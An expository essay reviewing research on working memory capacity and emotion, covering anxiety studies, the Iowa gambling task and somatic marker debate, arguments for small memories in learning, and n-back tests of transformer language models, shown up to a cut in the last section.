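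Money worries probably lower some people's test scores some of the time. The farmers' results are the most striking, but a harvest also changes how much people work, eat and sleep. The effects have been smaller and less reliable in experiments that isolate worry.

### Whether worry fills working memory

The usual explanation for all these losses is that worry occupies working memory. Eysenck (2007) describes worry as the component of anxiety that harms performance, because it uses up limited attention and temporary storage. Worry can also make people try harder, which would explain why anxious people often reach the right answer but take longer.

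Worry mostly takes the form of words, such as "What if I fail?". If these words fill working memory, they should interfere more with memory for letters and digits than for positions. Worry should also do more harm than physical arousal, such as a racing heart. The table gives Moran's estimates for these comparisons, again without the extreme results.

| Group of samples | How far anxious people scored below others (standard deviations) |
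|---|---|
| Verbal memory tests | 0.27 |
| Spatial memory tests | 0.38 |
| Anxiety measured as worry | 0.45 |
| Anxiety measured as physical arousal | 0.33 |
| Tests of storage alone | 0.30 |
| Tests of storage combined with another task | 0.35 |

Worry was associated with a larger loss than arousal was, but only 11 samples measured worry, and the difference could be due to chance. The loss was slightly smaller on verbal tests than on spatial ones. The theory predicts the opposite if worry is inner speech, though this difference could also be due to chance.

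Experiments that make people anxious give similar results. Shackman, Sarinopoulos and colleagues (2006) found that anxiety about a threat made people less accurate on spatial memory tasks but not on verbal ones. *The impact of anxiety upon cognition*, a review of experiments in which people expect an electric shock, reports that the threat doesn't reduce the number of digits they can repeat. The threat may mainly harm tasks such as the n-back, in which people must keep discarding letters that no longer matter. Other ways of making people anxious, including threatening pictures and ice-cold water, did reduce capacity, so the results depend partly on the method.

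*High Visual Working Memory Capacity in Trait Social Anxiety* (Moriya and Sugiura, 2012) found that people with more social anxiety had higher visual working memory capacity on a test of spotting changes in a display. The advantage shrank when participants also had to ignore distracting items. Anxious people may spread their attention widely to look for danger, which helps them take in a display but makes it harder to ignore distractions.

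These findings fit better with a loss of control over attention than with a loss of storage. Moran came to a similar view because anxious people did worse on both verbal and spatial tests, which have attention in common. However, *Associations between anxiety and working memory components in clinically evaluated children* points out that the theory had not been properly tested, because no single study had separated both the kinds of anxiety and the components of working memory.

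Another test of the explanation is to remove the worry and see whether performance recovers. Gerardo Ramirez and Beilock reported in 2011 that writing about their fears for ten minutes before a high-pressure mathematics test stopped students from doing worse under pressure. This would be good evidence that worry was using up their capacity, but the 2018 replication project could not reproduce the result.

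If anxiety mainly disrupts attention, a mind without anxiety would use its working memory better but would not hold more chunks in it. Lacking feelings would not guarantee this improvement, since a system without them could still be bad at ignoring irrelevant material.

### Logic problems about frightening subjects

In the experiments on anxiety, the anxiety usually has nothing to do with the task. Isabelle Blanchette and Anne Richards instead studied problems with emotional content. In 2004 they gave people arguments that began with an "if" statement. For example, an argument might say that if someone is ill, she stays at home, and that she is at home today. It doesn't follow that she is ill, because she may be at home for another reason.

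People made more logical errors when arguments contained emotional words. They also made more errors with neutral words that the researchers had previously paired with emotional pictures. Since those words were otherwise ordinary, the feeling attached to them must have caused the errors, rather than some other feature of emotional subjects.

In 2007 Blanchette, Richards and two colleagues reported a case in which strong emotion accompanied better reasoning. After suicide bombers killed 52 people in London in July 2005, the team gave syllogisms to people in London, in Manchester and in London, Ontario. Some of the syllogisms were about terrorism, and the wrong answer was often the more believable one. People in London, England, reported the strongest emotions and reasoned about terrorism most accurately.

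One explanation is that the Londoners' feelings came from the subject they were reasoning about and made them examine each claim more carefully. In the 2004 experiment with paired words, the feeling had no connection with the argument and could only interfere with reasoning. But participants were not randomly assigned to cities. The Londoners had probably read and argued about terrorism far more than the Canadians, and that familiarity alone could have improved their reasoning.

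Good moods may help people find unusual solutions. In a 1987 experiment by Alice Isen and colleagues, people had to fix a candle to a wall using only matches and a box of tacks. The solution is to empty the box and tack it to the wall as a shelf. Three-quarters of those who had just watched a comedy film solved the problem, compared with a fifth of those who had watched a neutral one. But each group had only about a dozen people, and a 2008 meta-analysis by Matthijs Baas, Carsten De Dreu and Bernard Nijstad suggests a much smaller effect. It put the correlation between good moods and creativity at 0.15, which is about 2% of the variance. A mind without moods would have to get this small benefit in some other way.

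### The Iowa gambling task

The neurologist Antonio Damasio and colleagues at the University of Iowa studied patients who made much worse decisions after damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the front of the brain. These patients had also lost some of their emotion, which suggests that emotion does more than distract people.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994), in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, describe a patient they call E.V.R. His general intellect was intact, and so was his working memory, as far as they had tested it. When someone described a social problem or a moral dilemma to him, his solutions were comparable to other people's. But in his own life he often made decisions that went against his interests, and he didn't learn from his mistakes.

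No laboratory test detected what was wrong with E.V.R., so the team invented one, now known as the Iowa gambling task. A player starts with $2,000 in play money and turns over cards from four decks. The player wins money on every card but also loses money on some. The player doesn't know the odds, or that the game will stop after 100 cards.

| Deck | Win per card | Losses in ten cards | Result after ten cards |
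|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | Down $250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | Down $250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | Up $250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | Up $250 |

The researchers compared 44 healthy people with E.V.R. and six similar patients. Healthy players tried every deck, preferred A and B at first, and gradually moved to C and D. The patients kept going back to A and B. After a heavy loss they avoided the deck that had caused it, as healthy players do, but returned to it sooner. Nine patients with damage elsewhere in the brain played like the healthy group. E.V.R. played again a month later, the day after that, and six months after that, but did no better, while healthy people improved with practice.

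In another version of the game, the losses came at once and the larger gains came later. The patients' choices depended more on the immediate losses than on the later gains, so they were not simply greedy. Bechara and colleagues concluded that the patients were insensitive to the future, whether good or bad.

The team then measured how well the players' skin conducted electricity, which increases with sweating, a common sign of emotional arousal. According to *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), healthy players began to sweat more when about to choose from a risky deck, and to avoid those decks, before they could say which decks were risky. The patients never developed this sweating response, and some still chose from the risky decks after working out which ones they were.

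Damasio explains these results with the somatic marker hypothesis. On this account, when someone considers an option, the brain reproduces part of the bodily feeling that followed similar choices in the past. A bad feeling steers the person away from the option and a good one steers them towards it, sometimes without their noticing. A person deciding whether to lend money to an unreliable cousin might feel uneasy before remembering any particular unpaid debt. Such feelings can also rule out most options at once, leaving fewer to reason about. If Damasio is right, emotion can reduce the load on working memory as well as add to it.

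### What the card players knew

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, doubted that healthy players chose well before they knew what they were doing. The Iowa team had asked players open questions such as "Tell me all you know about what is going on in this game", and people often leave tentative ideas out of their answers to such questions.

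Maia and McClelland asked 20 students the original questions and gave another 20 a detailed questionnaire. This second group rated each deck, estimated its wins and losses, and named the deck they would pick if they could use only one. The students answered after 20 cards and then after every ten. Because decks A and B pay best early on, Maia and McClelland also changed what counted as a good choice, judging each one by what that player had seen so far.

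Students asked the original questions reproduced the Iowa team's results. Most students given the detailed questionnaire could identify a good deck from the first time they were asked, and nearly everyone who chose well could also say which decks were best. They identified good decks more reliably than they chose them, perhaps because they were still exploring. Unconscious feelings are therefore not needed to explain their choices, though the results don't prove that knowledge guided those choices.

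The sweating may have been a reaction to uncertainty rather than a warning, because the bad decks also had the most variable results. In a study that Maia and McClelland cite, Ingrid Tomb and colleagues changed the game so that the good decks were more variable. Players then sweated more before choosing from the good decks, and chose from them more often.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* that the hypothesis had never depended on players being unaware of the odds. Its main claim is that emotion helps people act on what they know. They pointed to the patients who knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway, a behavior that experiments on healthy students can't explain.

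Those patients may have played poorly for another reason. Deck B usually pays $100 a card until about the ninth card, when it costs $1,250. To do well, a player must abandon a deck that has been winning. In *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage* (2005), Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that decks A and B no longer looked best at the start. Patients with ventromedial damage then did about as well as healthy people. Fellows and Farah conclude that the patients' poor play comes largely from difficulty with reversal learning, the ability to change a response when it stops being rewarded.

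Bechara and colleagues answered that people need an emotional "stop" signal to make such a change, so the somatic marker hypothesis covers reversal learning too. Maia and McClelland (2005) replied that the damaged area connects directly to a part of the brain that selects actions, so signals can reach it without going through the body. They also noted that the hypothesis seems to predict that the patients would have trouble with the rearranged decks, but they had none.

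The result with rearranged decks is, I think, the hardest for the hypothesis to explain.

The patients seem able to learn which options are good when nothing misleads them at first. Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence critically reviewed the somatic marker hypothesis, which holds that bodily feelings guide decisions, and concluded that it needs more evidence to remain tenable. Whether or not bodily feelings are involved, the patients show that someone can know the better option and still fail to choose it. A researcher who failed in the same way could waste years on a line of work that gave good results early on and then stopped.

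### Patients who invested better

Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*, designed a game in which weaker emotions should help. They recruited 15 patients with damage to one of several brain areas involved in emotion, all of whom had played the Iowa gambling task badly. Each player started with $20 and decided 20 times whether to invest $1 on a coin toss. Heads lost the dollar, and tails paid $2.50. Investing returned $1.25 on average, compared with $1 for keeping the money, and someone who invested every time had only about a 13% chance of ending with less than $20.

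| | Patients with damage to emotion areas | Healthy people | Patients with other brain damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 15 | 19 | 7 |
| Rounds in which they invested | 83.7% | 57.6% | 60.7% |
| Investment rate after a loss | 85.2% | 40.5% | 37.1% |
| Investment rate after a win | 84.0% | 61.7% | 75.0% |
| Average final amount | $25.70 | $22.80 | $20.07 |

All three groups invested often at first. Healthy people became more cautious as the game went on, especially after losing, while the patients with damage to emotion areas kept investing as often as before.

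The difference in earnings exaggerates the benefit. Each investment adds 25 cents on average, so at their investment rates these patients would be expected to finish with about $24.20 and the healthy people with about $22.90. The actual gap was $2.90 rather than $1.30, and most of the excess was luck with the coin. The investment rates are better evidence, and they also differ widely.

Patients with similar damage thus did worse than healthy people in the card game and better in the coin game. Shiv and colleagues note that players knew the odds only in the coin game, and that the brain may handle the two kinds of decision differently. The games also differ in what a player can learn from a loss. In the card game, a loss is evidence that the deck is bad, so a player who dislikes losing will learn to avoid that deck. Losing a coin toss doesn't help predict the next one, so the healthy players'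 caution only cost them money.

Most people refuse a single gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $150. Refusing once may be sensible for someone who can't spare $150, but over many such gambles the gains will very probably outweigh the losses. Someone who feels each loss separately will keep refusing and miss the likely overall gain.

The same reasoning fits much of the other evidence. Fear of an exam contains no information about the sums on the page, but a Londoner's fear of terrorism might draw attention to a weak argument about terrorism. The strength of the emotion probably matters too, since Moran found a larger loss in people with clinical anxiety than in others. A mind designed to ignore setbacks would do well where setbacks are random, but it would need another way to notice when they were evidence of a mistake.

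How patients do in the coin game is also a poor guide to how they do in life. Shiv warned that people with such damage typically lose their jobs and friends (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005).

### What a handful of patients can show

One patient is enough to disprove a general claim, and E.V.R. disproves the claim that normal intelligence and a normal working memory guarantee good decisions. Showing how often an injury has a particular effect takes many more patients. If seven randomly chosen patients all decided badly, the true proportion could still be as low as about 65%, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance that all seven would decide badly (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05). The researchers selected the 1994 patients because they already made bad decisions, so the study shows that the card game detects the problem but not how common the problem is.

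The Iowa studies also drew on the same registry of patients, so their results are not fully independent. Damage from strokes and tumours doesn't follow the boundaries between brain areas, and the ventromedial region includes nearly a dozen of them. Damage there can impair emotion, reversal learning and other abilities together, so researchers can't tell from a few patients which loss caused the bad decisions.

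These patients still have emotions. In the card game, they sweated after wins and losses as other people did, but not before risky choices. Most had also lived for decades before they were injured, so they had already learned how to behave and what to care about. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered similar damage before they were 16 months old. Unlike patients injured as adults, these two reasoned poorly about social and moral problems even when someone described the problems to them. They may never have learned what E.V.R. knew but could not use. An artificial mind built without emotions would be like them in having no earlier emotional life to learn from, although it could learn from what people have written about their own emotions.

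## Why a mind might need a small working memory and emotions

Some theorists think that a small working memory and emotions solve problems that any mind would have, including an artificial one. Relating many things at once takes a lot of processing, and a mind with several goals needs some way to drop one when another becomes urgent. These are good reasons to doubt that any mind could do without limits or interruptions, but much weaker reasons to think that it would need feelings or a working memory limit of about four chunks.

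### How the number of combinations grows

Four items form six pairs. A reasoner may also need to consider larger groups, because three facts together can imply something that no two of them imply. Each item is either in a group or out of it, so four items have 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 subsets, including single items and the empty set.

| Items | Pairs | Subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 16 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 |
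| 40 | 780 | About 1.1 trillion |
| 100 | 4,950 | About 1.3 × 10^30 |

A machine that examined a billion subsets a second would need about 40 trillion years to get through all the subsets of 100 items. Extra speed helps little, because each new item doubles the number of subsets. A mind with just enough time to examine every subset of four items could examine every subset of 17 if it ran ten thousand times faster. No physically possible mind can consider everything it knows in every combination, so every mind has to select what to consider.

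Comparing pairs takes much less computation. With the same increase in speed, a mind that can compare every pair among four items could compare every pair among 346. In a standard language model, each attention step compares every token, or word piece, with all the earlier ones, which comes to about five billion pairs in a text of 100,000 tokens.

The arithmetic therefore shows that relating everything takes a lot of work, but it doesn't show that four is the best number of items to hold. Finding the best number would also require knowing how useful each extra item is. And a mind could hold 100 items but examine only the most promising groups.

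One possible explanation for a working memory limit near four is that groups of about four are quick to search. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, Cowan discusses why capacity might fall in such a narrow range, and a 1972 paper by David Dirlam on efficient searching offers a proposal of this kind. Suppose someone has sorted 4,096 memories into groups, and those groups into larger groups, and finds a memory by checking labels one at a time. With groups of four, there are six levels and an average of 2.5 checks at each, or 15 checks in all. Groups of two or eight take 18 checks on average, and groups of 64 take 65.

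This result depends heavily on how the person searches. Someone who has ruled out every label but the last doesn't need to check that one. If they skip that check, groups of two become the best, requiring 12 checks compared with 13.5 for groups of four. A computer that goes straight to an item's address doesn't need groups.

### Learning grammar with a small memory

A small memory might help a mind learn, even if it later makes thinking harder. Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, tested this with a simple neural network that read sentences one word at a time and predicted the next word. Its only memory of earlier words was a copy of its internal state from the previous step. The sentences came from a small artificial language with relative clauses. In "boys who Mary chases feed cats", for example, the network has to remember the plural "boys" after reading the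 singular "Mary" to predict "feed" instead of "feeds".

The network failed when Elman trained it on the full language from the start. It sometimes matched a verb to a distant subject and then got a nearby pair wrong. Elman next limited its memory by wiping the copied state after every third or fourth word. In later phases he lengthened the interval to four to five words, then five to six, then six to seven, and finally stopped wiping the state. The first phase took 12 passes through the training sentences, and the later ones took five each. By the end, the network predicted words well, even in sentences it had never seen.

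Elman argues that the small memory worked as a filter. With a window of three or four words, the network could interpret only short, simple sentences, so it first learned to tell nouns from verbs and singular from plural. What it learned then ruled out many false solutions when it began to interpret longer sentences.

Starting small can also ruin learning, as Elman points out. Suppose a network has to output "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on. If it doesn't see the case where both are on until late in training, it will usually learn to output "yes" when at least one is on, and then be unable to correct the mistake. A restricted start helps only if the simple cases are a fair guide to the hard ones, which a researcher in a new field can't know in advance.

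Douglas Rohde and David Plaut could not reproduce the benefit. In *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language* (1997), they trained networks 240 times on six versions of a similar language, showing some networks simple sentences first and others the full mixture throughout. Starting with simple sentences gave no advantage in any version, and it was a greater handicap when clauses had to make sense together, as they do in English. For instance, only people could walk something, and it had to be a dog. In *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (1999), they reported that limiting memory was also unnecessary, and that it hindered learning as the language became more like English.

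Rohde and Plaut think these networks learn simple patterns before complex ones without any help. They set their networks' initial connection strengths between −1 and 1, while Elman set his between −0.001 and 0.001. A network whose connections all start near zero barely responds to its input at first, so Elman's may have needed help that theirs did not.

More recent experiments use transformers, the networks behind today's language models. Thamma and Heilbron (*Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, 2025) trained very small transformers on 10 million words, about as many as a child hears in the first two to five years. When the models' memory started fading with the most recent word, they did slightly worse and made spelling mistakes. When they kept the last three to seven words perfectly and only older words faded, they did slightly better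 than models with perfect memory. They scored 1.0 percentage point higher on a grammar test, and 2.3 points higher when trained on 100 million words.

These gains are small but consistent. Thamma and Heilbron suggest that fading memory helps by favoring nearby words, which usually matter most. They expect the benefit to shrink in models trained on billions or trillions of words, because those models can learn this pattern from the text.

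The results also vary with the method. In *Beyond Static and Linear*, Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gradually relaxed two kinds of memory limit during training. Grammar scores improved when the limit depended on the words in between, but not when it depended only on distance. An earlier study had reported gains with a limit based only on distance.

Even if Elman's original result is right, it supports a small memory in childhood and a large one afterwards. Elman's network needed its full memory to process long sentences. An engineer could train an artificial mind the same way and then give it as much memory as it could use.

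### Small samples and strong correlations

A small memory may also help people notice strong patterns. Kareev (2000), in *Seven (indeed, plus or minus two) and the detection of correlations*, assumes that people judge how two things are related from about seven remembered cases. If the true correlation is above 0.5, a sample that small is more likely than not to make it look stronger. People with small memories should therefore notice strong relationships early.

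Suppose someone wants to know whether a certain kind of cloud predicts rain. A day counts as a match if it has both the cloud and rain, or neither. If the cloud predicts rain, 80% of days match, and if it doesn't, 50% do. The table shows, for four rules, how often the person will detect a real link and how often they will see one that isn't there.

| Matches needed to conclude there is a link | Detects a real link | False alarm | Difference (percentage points) |
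|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 7 days | 57.7% | 6.3% | 51.4 |
| 12 of 14 days | 44.8% | 0.6% | 44.2 |
| 5 of 7 days | 85.2% | 22.7% | 62.5 |
| 10 of 14 days | 87.0% | 9.0% | 78.0 |

Seven days work better than 14 under the strict rules in the first two rows, but 14 days work better under the looser rules, and by a wider margin. Anderson and Doherty (2003), in *A Criterion-Specific Advantage for Small Samples in the Detection of Correlation*, found the same pattern when they simulated samples of five and ten. Samples of five did better only when the threshold for concluding that there was a link was a correlation of 0.8 or 0.9, while samples of ten did better at thresholds of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7.

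Peter Juslin and Henrik Olsson objected in 2005 that Kareev had looked only at cases where a link existed, and had not asked how likely a link is once someone has seen the sample. If only one kind of cloud in 20 predicts rain, someone who infers a link from six matches in seven days will be right only 33% of the time, compared with 78% for 12 matches in 14 days.

In *And yet the small-sample effect does hold* (2005), Kareev replied that the original analysis holds up if you carefully weigh the gains and losses from every outcome. That may be true for a hunter, who might starve after missing a real sign of game but loses only an afternoon by following a false one. False alarms do more harm to researchers, because they test many ideas that turn out to be wrong.

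In *Through a Narrow Window*, Kareev, Lieberman and Lev also tested the idea in two experiments, the first with 112 people. Participants with smaller memory spans perceived correlations as stronger, but this helps only if the correlation is real. In any case, someone who remembers 14 days can use the looser rule, or ignore half of the days and do exactly as well as someone who remembers seven. A larger memory should therefore be a disadvantage only to a mind that can't ignore some of what it remembers.

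### Doing several things with the same neurons

In a 2021 paper, Sebastian Musslick and Jonathan Cohen argue that people have difficulty doing several things at once because their brains are organised to learn quickly. A brain that uses the same neurons for related tasks can apply what it learns from one task to the others, but it mixes the tasks up if it does them together. Someone who sees the word "green" in red ink can read the word or name the ink colour, but not both at once, because both tasks depend on the same knowledge of colours. With a separate set of neurons for each task, the person could do both at once, but would have to learn the colours twice.

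In simulations that Cohen and colleagues published in 2014, even modest sharing sharply limited how many tasks a network could do at once, and making the network larger hardly helped. A limit on simultaneous tasks isn't quite the same as a limit on chunks in memory, although interference would explain both. Something similar may happen in language models, since *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* (2024) attributes both their success and their limits on the n-back task to the attention mechanism.

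An artificial mind can escape this trade-off in a way people can't, because its operators can copy it. Two copies of a trained network can do two tasks at once without learning anything twice. But if the tasks are parts of a single problem, someone or something still has to relate the copies' results to each other and combine them.

In *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity*, Soni and Frank (2025) offer a different reason for a small memory. They simulated two brain areas that help to store and retrieve items, and had the model remember the colours of bars at different angles. The model learned by trial and error which memory slot to use for each bar. It could also merge similar colours into one chunk, which made the memory of each colour less precise but left room for others. Models that could merge colours outperformed models that could not, even when the models that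 could not had more slots than there were bars.

Extra slots make learning harder because training has to identify which of the model's many choices led to a correct answer. With at most one bar per slot, there are 24 ways to put four bars into four slots and 1,680 ways to put them into eight. When the model uses fewer slots, each one gets more training.

The comparison shows that chunking can be worth more than extra slots. To show that a small memory is better in itself, researchers would have to compare models that can all chunk but differ in their number of slots. The difficulty also comes from having to learn where to put things. An ordinary computer program doesn't have to learn this because a programmer has specified it.

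### The best capacity for a given price

In 2020, Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out resource-rational analysis, a general method for explaining such limits. They assume that a mind makes the best use of the time and computing power it has, and then work out how it should think. The best strategy is the one with the highest expected benefit after accounting for the time and computing power it uses. A shopper who spends an hour finding the cheapest toothpaste gets the best price, but the strategy is poor because the saving is worth less than the hour.

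A made-up example shows how the same method applies to memory capacity. Suppose the first item in working memory is worth 32 points, each further item is worth half as much as the one before, and relating each pair of items subtracts one point. The fourth item adds 4 points and three pairs, for a net gain of one point. A fifth would add 2 points and four pairs, for a net loss of two, so the best capacity is four.

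If relating a pair took a thousandth as much energy, the best capacity would be 12. A limit that is ideal for a brain running on about 20 watts may therefore be much too low for a machine supplied by a power station. As with many explanations of this kind, the result depends on the numbers chosen. A different value for the first item could have given an answer of three or six, so getting four proves nothing without independent evidence for the values and energy requirements.

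Resource-rational models are more convincing when they predict something new. Thamma and Heilbron describe a 2022 model by Michael Hahn and colleagues that calculates which words a reader with limited memory should keep. It predicted people's reading times better than a model with perfect memory, especially for sentences with nested clauses. This suggests that people use their limited memory well, but not that the limit itself benefits them.

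In another 2020 paper, Griffiths argues that three limits have shaped human intelligence. People have only one lifetime to learn in, only one brain to think with, and no way to copy what they know directly into another brain. Machines can learn from far more text than anyone could read, use more processors and copy what they have learned. By this reasoning, an artificial mind would still have limits, but probably different ones.

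### Whether evolution simply left capacity low

Perhaps a small working memory has no benefit. In 2019 Liron Shapira asked whether some simple parameter controls human working memory capacity and "has been set tragically low". The question appears on the *Working Memory* page of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. The idea is that evolution could have given the brain more copies of whatever holds a chunk, but our ancestors got by without them.

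People differ in working memory capacity partly because of their genes, so natural selection probably had variation to act on. If a larger capacity had been very useful and had few drawbacks, it should have spread. But it may not have been very useful to people who hunted and gathered. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, or some 200 generations, and most people could not read until recently. People have therefore had little time to evolve adaptations to algebra or legal contracts.

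Chimpanzees give a rough idea of how much working memory capacity has changed. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported that a young chimpanzee called Ayumu was better than university students at remembering where numerals had flashed on a screen for about a fifth of a second. Ayumu had far more practice, though, and in 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns found that people could match him after practising. On this narrow test, human capacity doesn't seem to be much larger than a chimpanzee's, even though the human brain is much larger. Most of what people can do and chimpanzees can't must then come from something else, such as language.

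This evidence fits both views. Capacity may have stayed small because the drawbacks of a larger capacity were too great, or because nobody needed more. Shapira also assumes that adding units would enlarge working memory, but it might not if the limit comes mainly from interference.

### Why a robot might need to be interrupted

The arguments that a mind needs emotion start from the fact that a mind usually has more than one goal. Herbert Simon published an influential version in 1967. He assumed that a mind works mainly on one thing at a time. An animal that always finished one goal before starting the next would keep looking for food while a predator approached, so it needs a process that detects urgent needs and can interrupt whatever it is doing.

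Simon listed three sources of urgent needs that interrupt thought: sudden events such as a loud noise, bodily states such as hunger, and memories that cause anxiety. He identified emotion with this interruption and the changes that come with it, such as a faster heartbeat. On this view, emotion usually helps because it switches a person to a more important goal, but it does harm when it is too strong or lasts too long.

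Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher extended the argument to machines in their 1981 paper *Why Robots Will Have Emotions*. A robot in a complicated and changing world would have many motives and limited time to think about them. It would need a filter to stop trivial matters from interrupting important work. The filter would have to judge urgency quickly, because thinking each matter through would take up the robot's attention. The filter would sometimes be wrong, and the robot might keep returning to a problem it could do nothing about. Emotions would arise from parts the robot needed for other reasons, so nobody would have to build them in.

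A sensible filter would let through many false alarms. If checking a possible danger takes one minute and missing a real one loses 1,000 minutes, checking saves time on average whenever the chance of danger is above one in 1,000. The filter could therefore be working properly even if almost all of the checks found no danger. Some human worry may work the same way, and look irrational because we judge each false alarm separately and overlook the rare alarm that is real.

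These arguments make it unlikely that a mind with several goals could be completely free of distraction. But a machine might lose much less to each interruption. When someone presses a key, a computer's processor saves its place, deals with the key press and resumes exactly where it left off. A person interrupted while multiplying 47 by 36 may forget the intermediate result of 1,410 (47 × 30). A machine could also have a second copy of itself watch for danger while the first works, as long as they have a rule for when the second may interrupt.

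The keyboard example also shows that interruption need not involve feeling. A processor can respond to a key press, and a smoke alarm can wake a household, but no one supposes that either feels fear. Simon and Sloman's arguments are about what emotions do, so they are reasons for an artificial mind to have something that does the same job. Whether the machine would feel anything is a separate question, which depends on what produces consciousness.

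### The bottleneck in global workspace theory

Global workspace theory, a leading theory of consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars put forward in 1988, makes limited capacity essential to consciousness. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialised processes that work at the same time, outside our awareness. One might recognise faces while another keeps track of balance. They compete to get information into a shared workspace, which has room for very little. Information that gets in becomes available to all the other processes, and the theory holds that this makes it conscious. For example, when someone hears their own name across a noisy room, they can turn towards it, remember it and talk about it.

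In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues used this and other theories to draw up a list of features that would make an AI system more likely to be conscious. Four of them come from global workspace theory:

- several specialised systems that can work in parallel
- a workspace with limited capacity, so that information has to compete for entry
- a broadcast of the workspace's contents to all the systems
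- the ability to use the workspace to call on the systems one after another in a complex task

They concluded that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with these features. In 2024 Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argued that, if the theory is right, some language agents (programs that combine a language model with parts for memory and planning) already come close.

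On this theory, an artificial mind that gave every process access to everything at once might have no conscious experience. It could still be excellent at research, since the theory doesn't imply that solving problems requires consciousness. The theory is also compatible with a working memory much larger than a human's, as long as information still has to compete for a place in it. A mind with thousands of specialised processes and room for 400 items would still have a bottleneck if those processes together produced far more than 400 items.

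According to integrated information theory, a rival proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, consciousness depends on how strongly the physical parts of a system affect one another as a whole. A conventional computer chip scores very low on this measure whatever program it runs, so in this theory adding or removing a bottleneck in the software would not make the machine more or less conscious. Supporters of both theories helped design a large experiment, published in 2025, in which researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images. Some of the results went against each theory.

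Other critics doubt that the bottleneck limits experience even in people. In 1960 George Sperling flashed 12 letters in three rows of four, and people could name only about four of them. But when a tone just after the letters vanished indicated which row to report, they could name about three of the four letters in any row, so they must briefly have had access to about nine letters. The philosopher Ned Block argues that people consciously see nearly all of the letters but can hold on to only a few. If Block is right, the limit of about four applies to what people can report and reason with, and a mind without it could still be conscious. Supporters of global workspace theory reply that people see only a vague array of letters until the tone directs their attention to one row.

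## Tests of working memory in language models

Language models can store far more than the roughly four chunks that people can hold in working memory, because everything in the context window stays available to them. They still make some of the errors that people make on working memory tests, because similar items interfere with each other when a model uses them. Writing out intermediate steps removes most of these errors in simple arithmetic, and the newest models confuse similar items in very long texts much less than earlier ones.

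### How a transformer reads its context

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, networks that process text through a stack of layers. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, and every layer updates that list. A layer uses attention to bring in information from earlier in the text. It scores each earlier token's relevance to the current one, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of what the earlier tokens contain.

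To turn scores into weights, the model raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Suppose the model has to retrieve one letter out of three, and that letter scores 3 while the other two score 1. Since *e*³ is about 20.1 and *e*¹ is about 2.7, the right letter gets a weight of 20.1/(20.1 + 2.7 + 2.7) = 0.79, and the others get about 0.11 each. If the right letter stood for the number 10 and the others for 2 and 6, the weighted average would be 8.7 instead of 10, because some of the wrong letters' content is mixed in.

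With 100 wrong letters instead of two, the weight on the right one would fall to 0.07. The model can make up for this by giving the right letter a higher score, and a score of 7 would bring its weight back to 0.80. Each layer also has several attention heads, which do the same calculation with different scores, so one head can give high scores to copies of the current letter while another gives a high score to the letter just before the current one.

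Nothing in a language model's context window fades, and the model can access the first token as directly as the latest. This is like a person taking a memory test with the list of letters still in front of them. Because the model hasn't lost any of the letters, a failure on such a test must come from how it finds or uses them.

### Fifteen models on the n-back task

Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, tested 15 models on the n-back task. The models had between 70 million and 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Each list had 24 letters, including four lures. After a one-sentence instruction and three solved examples, the model marked each letter as a match or not. The earlier letters and their correct answers stayed in the model's input.

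Gong measured performance by sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), which compares the hit rate *H*, the proportion of matches that a model accepts, with the false-alarm rate *F*, the proportion of other letters that it accepts. The formula is d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. A model that accepts 90% of matches and 10% of other letters has a d′ of 1.28 − (−1.28) = 2.56. A model that accepts both equally often has a d′ of 0, so a model gains nothing by answering "no" every time.

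The table shows how d′ fell as the distance grew. Each percentage is the accuracy that the d′ would imply for a model equally accurate on matching and non-matching letters.

| Task | Median of the 15 models | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| 1-back | 2.57 (90% correct) | 4.28 (98%) |
| 4-back | 0.91 (68%) | 1.29 (74%) |
| 6-back | 0.52 (60%) | 1.15 (72%) |

Even so, the largest model did no worse than people on the 3-back task. Its d′ was 1.60, compared with about 1.1 for the students Kane and colleagues tested on ordinary letters. But the students had only three seconds per letter and couldn't look back.

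As in people, most errors were on lures, which are letters that match an earlier letter one step too near or too far back. In the 2-back task, the typical model wrongly labelled 79% of lures as matches, but only 4% of other non-matches. The model's attention may be too imprecise to pick out the letter two steps back, so it uses a neighbouring letter instead. Or it may pick out the right letter but then mix its content with that of other letters when it produces its answer.

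Gong could look inside the models to see which was happening, which nobody can do with a person. The first clue was that when the models missed a real match, they had usually found the right letter. In the 2-back task, the most important attention heads gave that letter at least as much attention as its neighbours in 84% of misses, and in the 3-back and 4-back tasks in more than 90%.

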